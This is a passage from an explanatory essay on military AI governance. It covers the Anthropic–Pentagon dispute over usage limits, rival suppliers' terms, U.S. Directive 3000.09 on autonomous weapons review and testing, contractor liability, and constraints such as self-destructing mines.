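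### Should a supplier have a say?

The Pentagon's case starts from democratic control. Voters choose the president, and Congress writes the laws and approves the military's budget, but nobody elected Amodei. If each supplier could forbid lawful uses, a commander with software from ten companies might have to follow ten policies, and a new chief executive at any of those companies could change its policy when the contract came up for renewal.

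Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, supported the government in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses", because this leaves the military uncertain about what it can do in an operation.

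Anthropic's case starts with its product's capabilities. Manufacturers routinely set limits on how customers should use a machine, and they often know its weaknesses better than the buyer. A company that believes its model cannot reliably tell a civilian from a fighter has good reason not to sell it for that purpose. The Pentagon tests models before using them, but it also wants a powerful system quickly.

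This argument supports the weapons limit better than the surveillance one. If Claude became reliable enough, Amodei's stated reason for keeping it out of autonomous weapons would no longer apply. His objection to surveillance was partly that the law had not kept up with AI. Updating the law is normally Congress's job, although a company may still refuse to take part until Congress acts.

The two positions conflict less than the public quarrel suggested. A government's right to decide how to fight does not entitle it to every company's product on its own terms, and it keeps that right when a company refuses a sale. If they cannot agree, the government can use another supplier, as Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon do. The Pentagon instead invoked a rarely used law, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law.

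A supplier can keep a clear conscience by letting the buyer leave, but this doesn't protect civilians if another company accepts the work without the limit. Outsiders who want a limit to apply to every supplier would need a law or a treaty.

### What Anthropic stood to gain

Anthropic had commercial reasons both to accept the Pentagon's terms and to refuse them. Accepting would have preserved its military business. By 26 February it also knew that Hegseth had threatened to cut it off from the military's contractors, and it refused anyway. The refusal is fairly strong evidence that its stated reasons were sincere, though it may have expected the threat to fail in court.

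Refusing also had advantages for Anthropic. The company presents itself as concerned with safety, and a public stand could appeal to customers and to the researchers it wants to hire. An AI failure that killed civilians could damage its much larger civilian business. Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations. The government's lawyers cited news reports from April and June that the company's revenue was growing. Lin gave the reports little weight because her order of 26 March had by then suspended most of the penalties.

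The limits that Anthropic kept may also have been among the easiest to keep. It had already given up most of its restrictions, and the Pentagon said it had no plans for the two uses that remained forbidden. The limits had therefore not yet prevented anything the Pentagon admitted wanting, though they could still have value.

Commercial rivalry also affected the dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. In an internal message that soon leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and some of its public statements "straight up lies". He may have been right about the safeguards, but OpenAI was Anthropic's main competitor.

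Public shareholders might press Anthropic to accept terms that win more contracts, but they might also fear a scandal if a customer misused its models.

### What the competitors accepted

Google had faced a similar choice eight years earlier. Thousands of its employees signed a letter protesting its work on Project Maven, which then used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms.

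Maven continued without Google, and Palantir took over much of the work. Google kept its pledge until February 2025, when it replaced it with more general promises of human oversight and respect for international law. Google argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments should work together on national security. In December 2025, its Gemini model became the first available on GenAI.mil.

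Google could enforce its pledge by refusing the work, but nobody outside the company could stop it from dropping the pledge. The main pressure for the constraint had come from its employees, and by 2025 the company faced rivals that were already selling to the military.

OpenAI loosened its limits in stages. Until January 2024 its usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. That month The Intercept, a news site, reported that OpenAI had deleted those words but still banned using its services to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said it wanted to allow national security work that fitted its mission. In late 2024 it began working with Anduril, an American weapons company, on defences against drones, and in 2025 it received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

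In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. The wording OpenAI published bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit mostly repeats rules that already bind the Pentagon, and it does not prohibit any use those rules permit. OpenAI argued that the contract referred to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so a later change would not loosen the limit. Within days, after critics called the original terms too weak, OpenAI added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans.

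OpenAI said it also had technical safeguards and would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety software and involve staff with security clearances. If it carries out these plans, it will have more practical control over its models than Anthropic had over Claude. The Pentagon therefore seems to have accepted from OpenAI a degree of technical control similar to what it had wrongly attributed to Anthropic. It may have treated the two companies differently because it trusted OpenAI more, or because OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording. Only an actual disagreement over how its models are used would show whether OpenAI would ever block a paying customer.

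xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly agreed that February to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems for any lawful purpose. Hegseth's remark that he had many other suppliers was accurate, and it weakened Anthropic's position. A limit that only one supplier insists on can delay a determined buyer, but it seldom stops one for long.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court while their employers continued to sell AI to the Pentagon.

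## US rules for approving, testing and buying autonomous weapons

The "any lawful use" memorandum is meant to stop suppliers from limiting what the Pentagon does with their products. If it works, the only remaining limits will be the law and the Pentagon's own rules. For autonomous weapons, the main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. A directive is an internal order that binds the whole department, but the department's leaders can rewrite it.

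The 2023 revision changed little. The core of the directive stayed the same, according to the Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) found more clarification than substantial change.

### Which weapons need special approval

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after activation, even if an operator is watching and could stop it.

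A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. The group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. A drone sent after three tanks that a soldier has picked out is therefore semi-autonomous, but it would be autonomous if it searched a valley for any tank of that model.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, but semi-autonomous ones do not. The directive also exempts some defensive and non-lethal weapons from this approval and leaves others out altogether. Here are some examples:

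| Weapon | Senior approval needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks three tanks chosen by a soldier | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| New drone that searches an area for any tank of one model | Yes | Nobody has selected the individual tanks |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship | No | Defence against objects in a sudden or massed attack is exempt |
| Similar gun that fires at people approaching a base | Yes | The exemption covers only objects |
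| Landmine | No | The directive does not apply to mines |
| Autonomous cyber weapon | No | The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities |

Another gap, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), is that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

Several exemptions depend on how the military intends to use a weapon, and that intention can change after delivery. For example, a missile that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely to find only the target they chose. A less careful crew could make it more like an autonomous weapon without changing the software. Commanders need approval to use or modify a weapon outside its exempt purpose, but they are also best placed to notice when someone has done so without it.

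### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive's central rule requires designers to let the people who command and operate a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls the word "a flexible term" because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. A person must take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but does not have to control each shot.

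This flexibility makes sense because a ship's crew facing twenty incoming missiles cannot approve each interception, whereas someone hunting one vehicle in a city can usually take another look. But the flexibility also lets the department decide for itself whether it has met the standard.

Officials sometimes describe the rule as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a department official as saying in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". But the directive has never required this. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, explained this and noted that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the policy.

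The official may have described normal practice accurately, but the department could end that practice without changing the directive. The difference between practice and written rules also matters for OpenAI's contract, whose limit on autonomous weapons applies only where existing rules require human control.

### Two senior reviews and a duty to test

Three officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check the design and the plans for testing it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for instructions. The officials must also verify that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed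 a preliminary review.

The weapon needs a second approval before the armed forces can put it into use. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the three officials now look for results instead of plans. They want evidence that the weapon works in realistic conditions, that operators understand its limits, and that someone will monitor it for changes that could cause failures. They also want a full legal review.

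Engineers must also show that they can quickly reprogram the weapon if it does something unintended. This requirement is sensible, but the same ability would let them loosen the weapon's constraints just as quickly.

Semi-autonomous weapons must also be tested, whichever purchasing route the department uses. Testers must assume that the enemy will adapt, for example with jamming or decoys. After the initial tests in realistic conditions, any change to the software requires new tests to confirm that critical safety features still work.

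The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest possible level, since a weapon that never fired would be safe but useless. This guards against false refusals, but it lets the department decide how many mistaken attacks are acceptable.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive both senior reviews at the request of the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries. The directive does not define urgency or set a time limit. The waiver does not remove the duty to test or to obey the laws of war, but the senior officials no longer have to look at the test results before soldiers use the weapon.

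### The buyer checks its own weapon

The department that wants the weapon therefore also writes the constraint, runs the tests, judges the results and decides whether to waive the reviews. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the officials who vote before development begins. He negotiated with Anthropic and then wrote the assessment that the company was a risk. He may judge weapons fairly, but his job also includes getting new technology to the armed forces.

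The working group that advises the reviewers includes lawyers and representatives of the test office, but every member must be a government employee or serve in the armed forces. No member is assigned to represent civilians where the weapon will be used. Arkin's two-key override had a similar weakness.

The conflict is milder here than in Arkin's design because the officials are not under fire and their jobs differ. The under secretary for policy, for example, has to deal with allies who would be furious if an American weapon killed their citizens. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about an update because he trusted the military to prioritise reliability. That trust seems well placed for errors that kill American soldiers or waste ammunition, but it is less reassuring for errors that kill civilians without harming the mission.

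Outsiders can seldom tell how well the reviews work. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular system. Senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Human Rights Watch has urged the department to make the reviews transparent and limit waivers. Some secrecy is necessary, since test results could show an enemy how to defeat a weapon. But the department could publish how many weapons it has reviewed, rejected and exempted without revealing how they work.

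### Fewer testers and fewer civilian-harm specialists

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the department's most independent evaluator of weapons, and the director's office oversees testing in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 because it doubted that the armed services would judge their own weapons strictly. The director answers to the secretary but also reports to Congress.

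In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that went beyond what the law required and slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

The cut leaves fewer people to review a service's test plan and object that it is too easy. It did not eliminate half the tests, because the services still run most of them themselves. The next budget request would go further, reducing the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

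Over the same period, the Pentagon sought much more money for autonomous weapons. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys and develops them, started in late 2025 with $225 million. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for the group, 240 times as much, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

The department also cut its work on civilian harm. Under a 2022 plan, it had set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence with about 30 staff and put specialists in the commands that run American wars. In early 2025 it moved to close the centre, although Congress had written it into law, and Central Command lost nearly all of its specialists. Hegseth generally explained such changes by saying that the armed forces should focus on lethality and had been subject to overbearing rules.

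These specialists study why strikes kill civilians, though they do not approve weapons. Without their knowledge, a tester may not know which mistakes to look for. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hegseth in June 2026 whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had anyone assigned to this work (Gallego (2026)). A week later, Gallego had received no answer.

### The order to rewrite the directive

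On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) aims to speed up the use of AI by removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for rigorous testing, for AI systems that people can monitor and correct, and for commanders to remain accountable.

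The deadline was 3 September. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text probably still applies. Since 2023 the law has required the secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and explain why.

A yearly review could help the rules keep up with the technology, but it also gives anyone who finds a constraint inconvenient a regular chance to loosen it. In his letter, Gallego warned that a rushed rewrite could lead to accidents that kill American troops or civilians in host countries, and that an enemy might deliberately provoke such accidents to make the United States lose its foreign bases.

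The order also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, prevent its use, or modify it significantly without permission. This directly weakens one check, because a supplier that runs its model on its own servers would lose the power to cut off a customer who misused it. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can make exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that the order places accountability for AI within the chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

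People who expect a rewrite disagree about the definitions. CSIS argues that officials still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or missile, even though the decision about what to strike is moving into software that directs many drones at once. It wants the definition to cover any software agent that can select and engage targets by itself. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for a more modest update and draws attention to weapons that could run fully autonomously but that the military fields as semi-autonomous by policy.

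CSIS is right that the software matters more than the munition. The directive's present wording could already cover such software, since it depends on what a system does. But the directive excludes autonomous systems that are not "weapon systems", and officials could argue that a program on a server is not one. Tan's weapons raise a different problem, because an operator might switch one to autonomous mode when jamming breaks the radio link. Neither approach would cover a system like Lavender, because a human has formally selected each target as long as an officer approves it, even after 20 seconds of review.

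### New organisations for buying faster

Hegseth reorganised the purchase of drones and drone defences several times in 2026. In July, Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single manager for all unmanned offensive and defensive systems, who reports directly to the department's leadership. One manager is easier to hold responsible than a dozen separate offices, but the change also leaves fewer people who might object to a weapon. The manager will also presumably be judged on how quickly drones arrive.

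In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A service such as the Army buys equipment and trains people, while a combatant command normally uses what the services provide. The new command would do some of both. Planners want it to begin operating by October 2027 and hope to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

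A command that both buys and uses weapons could improve safety, since its buyers would hear quickly from its users. It would also put the buyer's and the commander's interests in one organisation. Special Operations Command already has both roles, and Directive 3000.09 requires its commander, among other officials, to test new weapons and arrange legal reviews. The directive gives other combatant commanders duties for using weapons but not for developing them. A new version should therefore explicitly assign the development duties to the Autonomous Warfare Command.

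Creating the command requires an act of Congress, but the planners wrote on 30 November that if Congress did not pass one, the secretary could "delegate available authorities as necessary". The department might then build much of the organisation before Congress decided what checks it needed.

The Pentagon has pushed most directly for speed with counter-drone weapons. In October a spokesperson for its counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Under a revised memorandum of 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

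Such a record could expose pointless delays. It also gives a reviewer a reason to approve a doubtful request, because a refusal goes on file with the organisation that wants the weapon. The reviewer's incentives would be more balanced if the same file also recorded approvals that led to accidents.

Under the memorandum, the task force's own legal adviser also passes completed legal reviews to the department's general counsel. This may save time, but the adviser works for the task force, which is trying to speed up approval. Many counter-drone weapons will be exempt from the senior reviews because they defend bases against machines, so these ordinary approvals are often the main check. Such weapons pose less risk to bystanders than weapons that attack people, but a falling drone or a jammed aircraft can still hurt someone.

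### Why contractors have little to fear in court

In other industries, fear of lawsuits gives manufacturers a reason to keep safety features that their customers find annoying. American military contractors have much less to fear because of the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.*

David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned after a crash off the coast of Virginia in 1983. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court reversed the verdict. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court and, by five votes to four, recognised a defence for contractors who meet three conditions:

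- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of any dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that designing military equipment involves a trade-off between safety and combat effectiveness, and that the government should make it. If juries could second-guess that choice, contractors would raise their prices to cover the risk of liability. The argument is fair when officials actually considered the trade-off. A contractor should not have to pay damages over a hatch design that the Navy deliberately chose.

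The defence would protect a designer that left a no-fire zone out of an autonomous weapon if the buyer had approved a precise design without one. The duty to warn gives the designer a reason to disclose dangers it knows about, but little reason to look for others.

The defence may not fit AI well. If a contract required software to recognise tanks with a certain accuracy and left everything else to the designer, a court could find that the government had not approved precise specifications for the part that failed. Nobody knows how courts would treat a trained model whose behaviour no engineer specified in detail.

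Civilians harmed in war face a further obstacle because the law preserves the government's immunity from claims over wartime combat. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the government and companies that had worked on the ship's Aegis air-defence system. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the claims in *Koohi v. United States*, applying the immunity to the government and extending its protection to the contractors. Courts have since disagreed about how far that protection should reach.

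The department can still reject a weapon or sue a contractor that breaks its contract, but it is less likely to do either over a missing constraint that it never wanted.

### Requirements that a weapon can fail

One remedy is to write the constraint into the purchase contract in terms testers can measure. The contract could specify how often the weapon may enter a no-fire zone, under what conditions, and how many lawful targets it must still be able to attack. Without a minimum number of targets, a designer could pass the test with a weapon that never fired. "The weapon shall avoid harm to civilians" is a poor requirement because almost any result could satisfy it.

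A strict requirement needs a lot of tests. Suppose a contract allows the weapon to violate a no-fire zone in at most 1 per cent of its approaches. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a violation is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01, this chance falls below 5 per cent after 299 trials. So if a weapon completes 299 trials without a violation, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true violation rate is below 1 per cent. For a limit of one in 1,000, they would need 2,995 trials without a violation. Most of these would have to be simulated, so the result would depend on how accurately the simulation represented streets, jamming and people.

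Directive 3000.09 already calls for concrete, testable requirements, but only for a weapon's non-AI parts and for the department's general principles on AI ethics. The recognition software needs them more than the other parts do, because it determines whom the weapon attacks. Measurable requirements would also make the Boyle defence fairer, because it would protect only contractors that met them. But the buyer writes the requirements and can leave out a no-fire zone it doesn't want. A buyer in a hurry can also accept a weapon that failed to meet them.

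### Fresh approval after software changes

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon needs both senior reviews again if, after it has passed its tests, its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive does not specify how much an algorithm has to change.

Small updates can add up to a different weapon from the one that three senior officials approved. Suppose a weapon fires only if it is at least 95 per cent certain of its target. An update that lowers the threshold to 93 per cent hardly seems to need the officials' attention, but ten such updates lower it to 75 per cent.

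Comparing every update with the approved version, rather than the previous update, would reveal this. The department could also list in advance the settings that always need fresh approval, such as certainty thresholds, target types and the size of protected zones. Both changes seem small compared with the damage they could prevent.

Sending every update to three senior officials would be unworkable. Drone units in Ukraine need to respond quickly when the enemy changes its jamming, and delaying an update can also endanger civilians by leaving errors uncorrected. For routine changes, automated tests could check that the protective constraints still work, and the directive already encourages such tools. Someone other than the unit or company that made the change should also see the results.

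### Independent testers and notice to Congress

Testers can resist pressure more easily if they do not depend on the programme they are testing for money or promotion. Uber created a separate safety department after the Tempe crash for much the same reason. The Pentagon's test office had its own director and could report to Congress, but Hegseth still halved its staff. Congress could set a legal minimum for the office's staff or funding, which would make it harder to shrink. A secretary could still appoint a compliant director, though, and a large office can also waste time.

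The U.S. Congress's *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the defence act for fiscal 2026, requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about any waiver within 30 days. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. Its main part must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. An earlier act requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act adds legal reviews to that report.

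The notice deters careless waivers, because the deputy secretary has to give a reason that may look bad later. But it can arrive a month after the decision, when soldiers may already have used the weapon. The committees also cannot cancel a waiver on their own. The notice does not cover weapons that officials class as semi-autonomous, because these need neither the senior reviews nor a waiver. The directive calls for the department to document such classifications, so sending Congress a list of them would add little work.

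### Legal reviews in the United States and Britain

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its own policy has required legal reviews of weapons since the 1970s.

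A legal review can stop a weapon that nobody could use lawfully. It is less useful for one that is lawful in some places and not in others, as most autonomous weapons are likely to be. Lawyers might reasonably approve a weapon for attacking radars in a desert, and a commander might later send it to a city. The review would protect civilians better if the conditions the lawyers relied on became limits in the software or in binding orders. A large software update should also require another review, because the lawyers examined only the earlier version.

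Governments conduct these reviews themselves, and Article 36 does not require them to publish the results. A lawyer who works for the ministry that wants the weapon can still review it honestly and resist pressure to approve it, but outsiders have to trust that this happens.

Britain has ratified the protocol, so its reviews are a treaty obligation. It would have to change or leave the treaty to abolish them, whereas the Pentagon could simply revise its policy. Britain's military AI rules, JSP 936, call for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, a professional development site run by the Australian Army. Broader British policy is to achieve "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", which leaves the Ministry of Defence about as much room for interpretation as the American wording does. Military lawyers inside the ministry carry out the reviews,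 so in Britain too the buyer checks its own weapons.

### The defence bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to write much of Directive 3000.09 into law. Its draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require commanders and operators to keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to stop them and fail-safes that permit manual control, and record how they select targets. The bill would also make the existing review process a legal requirement, set up a database of failures and near misses, and ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

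The bill urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and recommends a command for robotics and autonomous systems. Much of the text came from Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft.

Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy pilot, wrote the provision on human responsibility. According to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), it would effectively prevent a rewritten directive from removing humans from decisions to kill. The committee approved the bill 18 to 9, but Kelly voted against it because of its $1.15 trillion cost and what he saw as the administration's lack of transparency.

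A law would be harder to weaken than a directive, because the department could not change it alone. The database would also give testers and lawmakers evidence they now lack. But the bill leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" largely undefined, and a commander can accept responsibility for a weapon without understanding it. The requirement for manual control could also be hard to meet. If jamming cuts a drone's radio link, nobody can take over, so the Pentagon might need to control drones through optical fibre, program them to break off an attack when they lose contact, or argue for a loose reading of the law.

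The House committee's version asks the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but leaves it more discretion. In July the Arms Control Association called the path to final passage uncertain. Both chambers must agree on one text before it can become law, and negotiators could keep the Senate's language, adopt the House's or drop both.

### Delay also costs lives

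The best objection to stricter checks is that soldiers and civilians may die while officials deliberate. In February 2005 Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 vehicles designed to survive roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not make them a top priority until 2007, and in the meantime bombs killed many troops in less protected vehicles. The new counter-drone rules are meant to avoid a similar delay. Late delivery of an air-defence weapon can also leave civilians in a city exposed to attack.

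CSIS makes a broader version of this argument, calling indefinite caution "not a neutral posture". Russia is learning from every drone it sends into Ukraine, and CSIS thinks the United States cannot learn as fast by deliberating. CSIS proposes trying out autonomy now in training and exercises. This is sensible, partly because exercises can reveal dangerous behaviour before anyone uses the weapon in a war.

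The argument for speed is strongest for defensive weapons aimed at machines, which the directive already exempts from senior review if operators supervise them. The argument is weaker for weapons that search for people, because their mistakes also kill and more of their victims are likely to be bystanders. The Marines' vehicles protected their occupants without selecting anyone to attack.

Some checks also take less time than others. Comparing a new software version with the approved one could take hours, and notifying Congress afterwards causes no delay. Thousands of field trials could take months, but engineers can start simulated trials while they are still building the weapon. The deputy secretary can already grant a waiver in a real emergency, so anyone who wants to loosen the ordinary rules needs another reason.

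## Designs that make constraints harder to remove

The Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own rules for autonomous weapons, and most armed forces have similar freedom. Some engineers and researchers have therefore looked for constraints that would be difficult to remove. One such constraint makes a landmine destroy itself. It has been in service for decades, and a treaty requires it.

### Mines with a time limit

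An ordinary landmine can kill someone years after it is laid. Most self-destructing American mines have a timer that blows them up after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, according to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors. If that fails, the mine's battery runs out within 120 days and the mine permanently stops working.

An army that has moved on would rather not pay to clear a minefield it no longer needs, so the timer disables the mines without relying on the army to do it. The operator loses some protection, because the timer may run out while the enemy is still close.

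The United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996) requires such mechanisms in anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At most 10 per cent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The protocol took effect in December 1998, and the United Nations lists 107 parties.

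Suppose an aircraft scatters 1,000 mines that only just meet this standard. After 30 days, 100 of them have failed to destroy themselves. After 120 days, one still works, so the backup must have disabled the other 99. Those 99 still contain explosive, and a farmer who finds one cannot tell it from the live mine, so someone has to clear all 100.

The timer also doesn't protect people who walk into the minefield before it runs out. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires self-destruction or a similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible".

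Mines may fail to self-destruct more often in war than their owners expect. The Pentagon told GAO that 99.99 per cent of its mines would self-destruct. American forces used about 118,000 in the 1991 Gulf War, so about 12 should have been left over. But *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, published by the American watchdog group POGO, reports that a clearance contractor found 1,977 in one of seven sectors of Kuwait.

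The Department of Defense called the contractor's data unreliable, pointing out that the contractor had reported 746 mines of one type when American forces had fired only 432 of them. This is a good objection, but even if the total included all 746 and every one was a mistake, 1,231 mines would remain, about 100 times as many as expected. Even the full 1,977 would be less than 2 per cent of the mines used, well within the protocol's 10 per cent limit, although the other six sectors would add to it.

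Commanders have their own reasons to want the self-destruct mechanism to work, since a mine that reliably destroys itself won't later block the army that laid it. GAO found that some commanders had been reluctant to lay mines where American or allied troops might later need to cross, partly because more munitions had malfunctioned than they expected.

### Changes in American mine policy

American rules on where soldiers may use mines have changed repeatedly. In 2014 the Obama administration banned the use of anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. President Trump cancelled the ban in 2020, and the White House said the ban could put American troops at "a severe disadvantage". In June 2022 the Biden administration promised not to develop, produce or acquire such mines, according to the Stimson Center, a think tank. In late 2024 it agreed to send some to Ukraine, as Arms Control Today's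 *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports.

Hegseth dropped the Biden policy in December 2025. His interim rules, issued by the Department of War (2025), set no geographic limits and let the heads of combatant commands approve the use of mines. But they require every mine to self-destruct within 30 days and to have a backup. These requirements are stricter than the protocol's because they also cover anti-vehicle mines.

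The mechanism inside the mine has therefore outlasted several policies on where to lay the mine. Two likely reasons are the treaty and the mechanism's usefulness to the army.

The interim rules may already have affected civilians. In March 2026 Iranian state media showed what looked like American anti-vehicle mines near Shiraz. CBS News could not verify the images, and Central Command declined to comment. A Human Rights Watch adviser told the network that vehicles other than tanks could set the mines off. The organisation's Washington director told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that civilian casualties from these mines, if confirmed, would show why decades of work to ban them should not be undone. In April, Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked whether the United States had laid mines there and how it guarded against malfunctions.

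Failure rates will matter more if machines can lay mines faster. The US Army is testing an autonomous version of a dispenser that can spread 960 mines over 32 acres (Sampson, 2026, *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying*).

### A weapon that checks only for protected signs and places

*AI in Weapons*, by Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, cites self-destructing mines as a technological solution to a humanitarian problem. Scholz was chief scientist of an Australian defence research centre, and Galliott studied the ethics of military technology. They propose another simple constraint for weapons in general, which they call MinAI, short for "minimally-just" AI.

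People would choose the target in the usual way. As the weapon approached, its software would look for a red cross, a signal of surrender, or a hospital, school or religious site on a stored list. If it found one the planners had not expected, the weapon would abort the attack and log the reason. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) contrast this design with Arkin's governor, which also tries to judge proportionality and apply the rules of engagement. They argue that such complex reasoning creates more opportunities for fatal errors.

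The design mainly guards against mistakes. A commander who mistakes a hospital for an ammunition store will usually be glad if the missile turns away. But the weapon reacts only to things the planners did not expect, so it would not stop a commander who knew about the hospital and decided to attack it anyway.

A narrow constraint might also last longer, because it would annoy its users less. Suppose each check in a weapon's software wrongly blocks 1 per cent of lawful shots, independently of the others. Two checks would wrongly block about 2 per cent of lawful shots (1 − 0.99²), while 20 checks would block about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰). Soldiers could put up with 2 per cent much more easily.

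This argument is sound for everyday irritation, but weaker when a single false refusal could be disastrous. The Minuteman lock had only one function, and Strategic Air Command still left its crews with everything they needed to open it. Even a perfectly accurate check can be unwelcome if it blocks an attack the commander badly wants to make, such as one on fighters who have taken over a clinic.

Such a narrow constraint also leaves many people unprotected. Most homes have no protective sign, so this weapon would have spared few of the families killed in their houses in Gaza. In Minab, a list of schools based on public maps might have stopped the missiles, but one based on the outdated military database would have contained the same error.

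One objection is that fighters could put red crosses on their own vehicles. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is already illegal, that the Red Cross could help identify false signs, and that surveillance might notice new ones. Once planners had checked a sign and found it false, they could expect it, and the weapon would attack despite it. This requires time to check, which is harder to find when a vehicle appears an hour before the strike. A real ambulance crew may also have arrived too recently for anyone to have registered it.

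Someone could also try to fool the recognition software directly. Galliott and Scholz cite one experiment in which altered stop signs fooled an image-recognition program every time, and another in which a different kind of program recognised the same signs without error. They want the code and training images made public so that researchers can find and fix weaknesses. That would help outsiders check the constraint, but an enemy could study the same material. Each successful deception would also give commanders a better reason to ask for the constraint to be removed.

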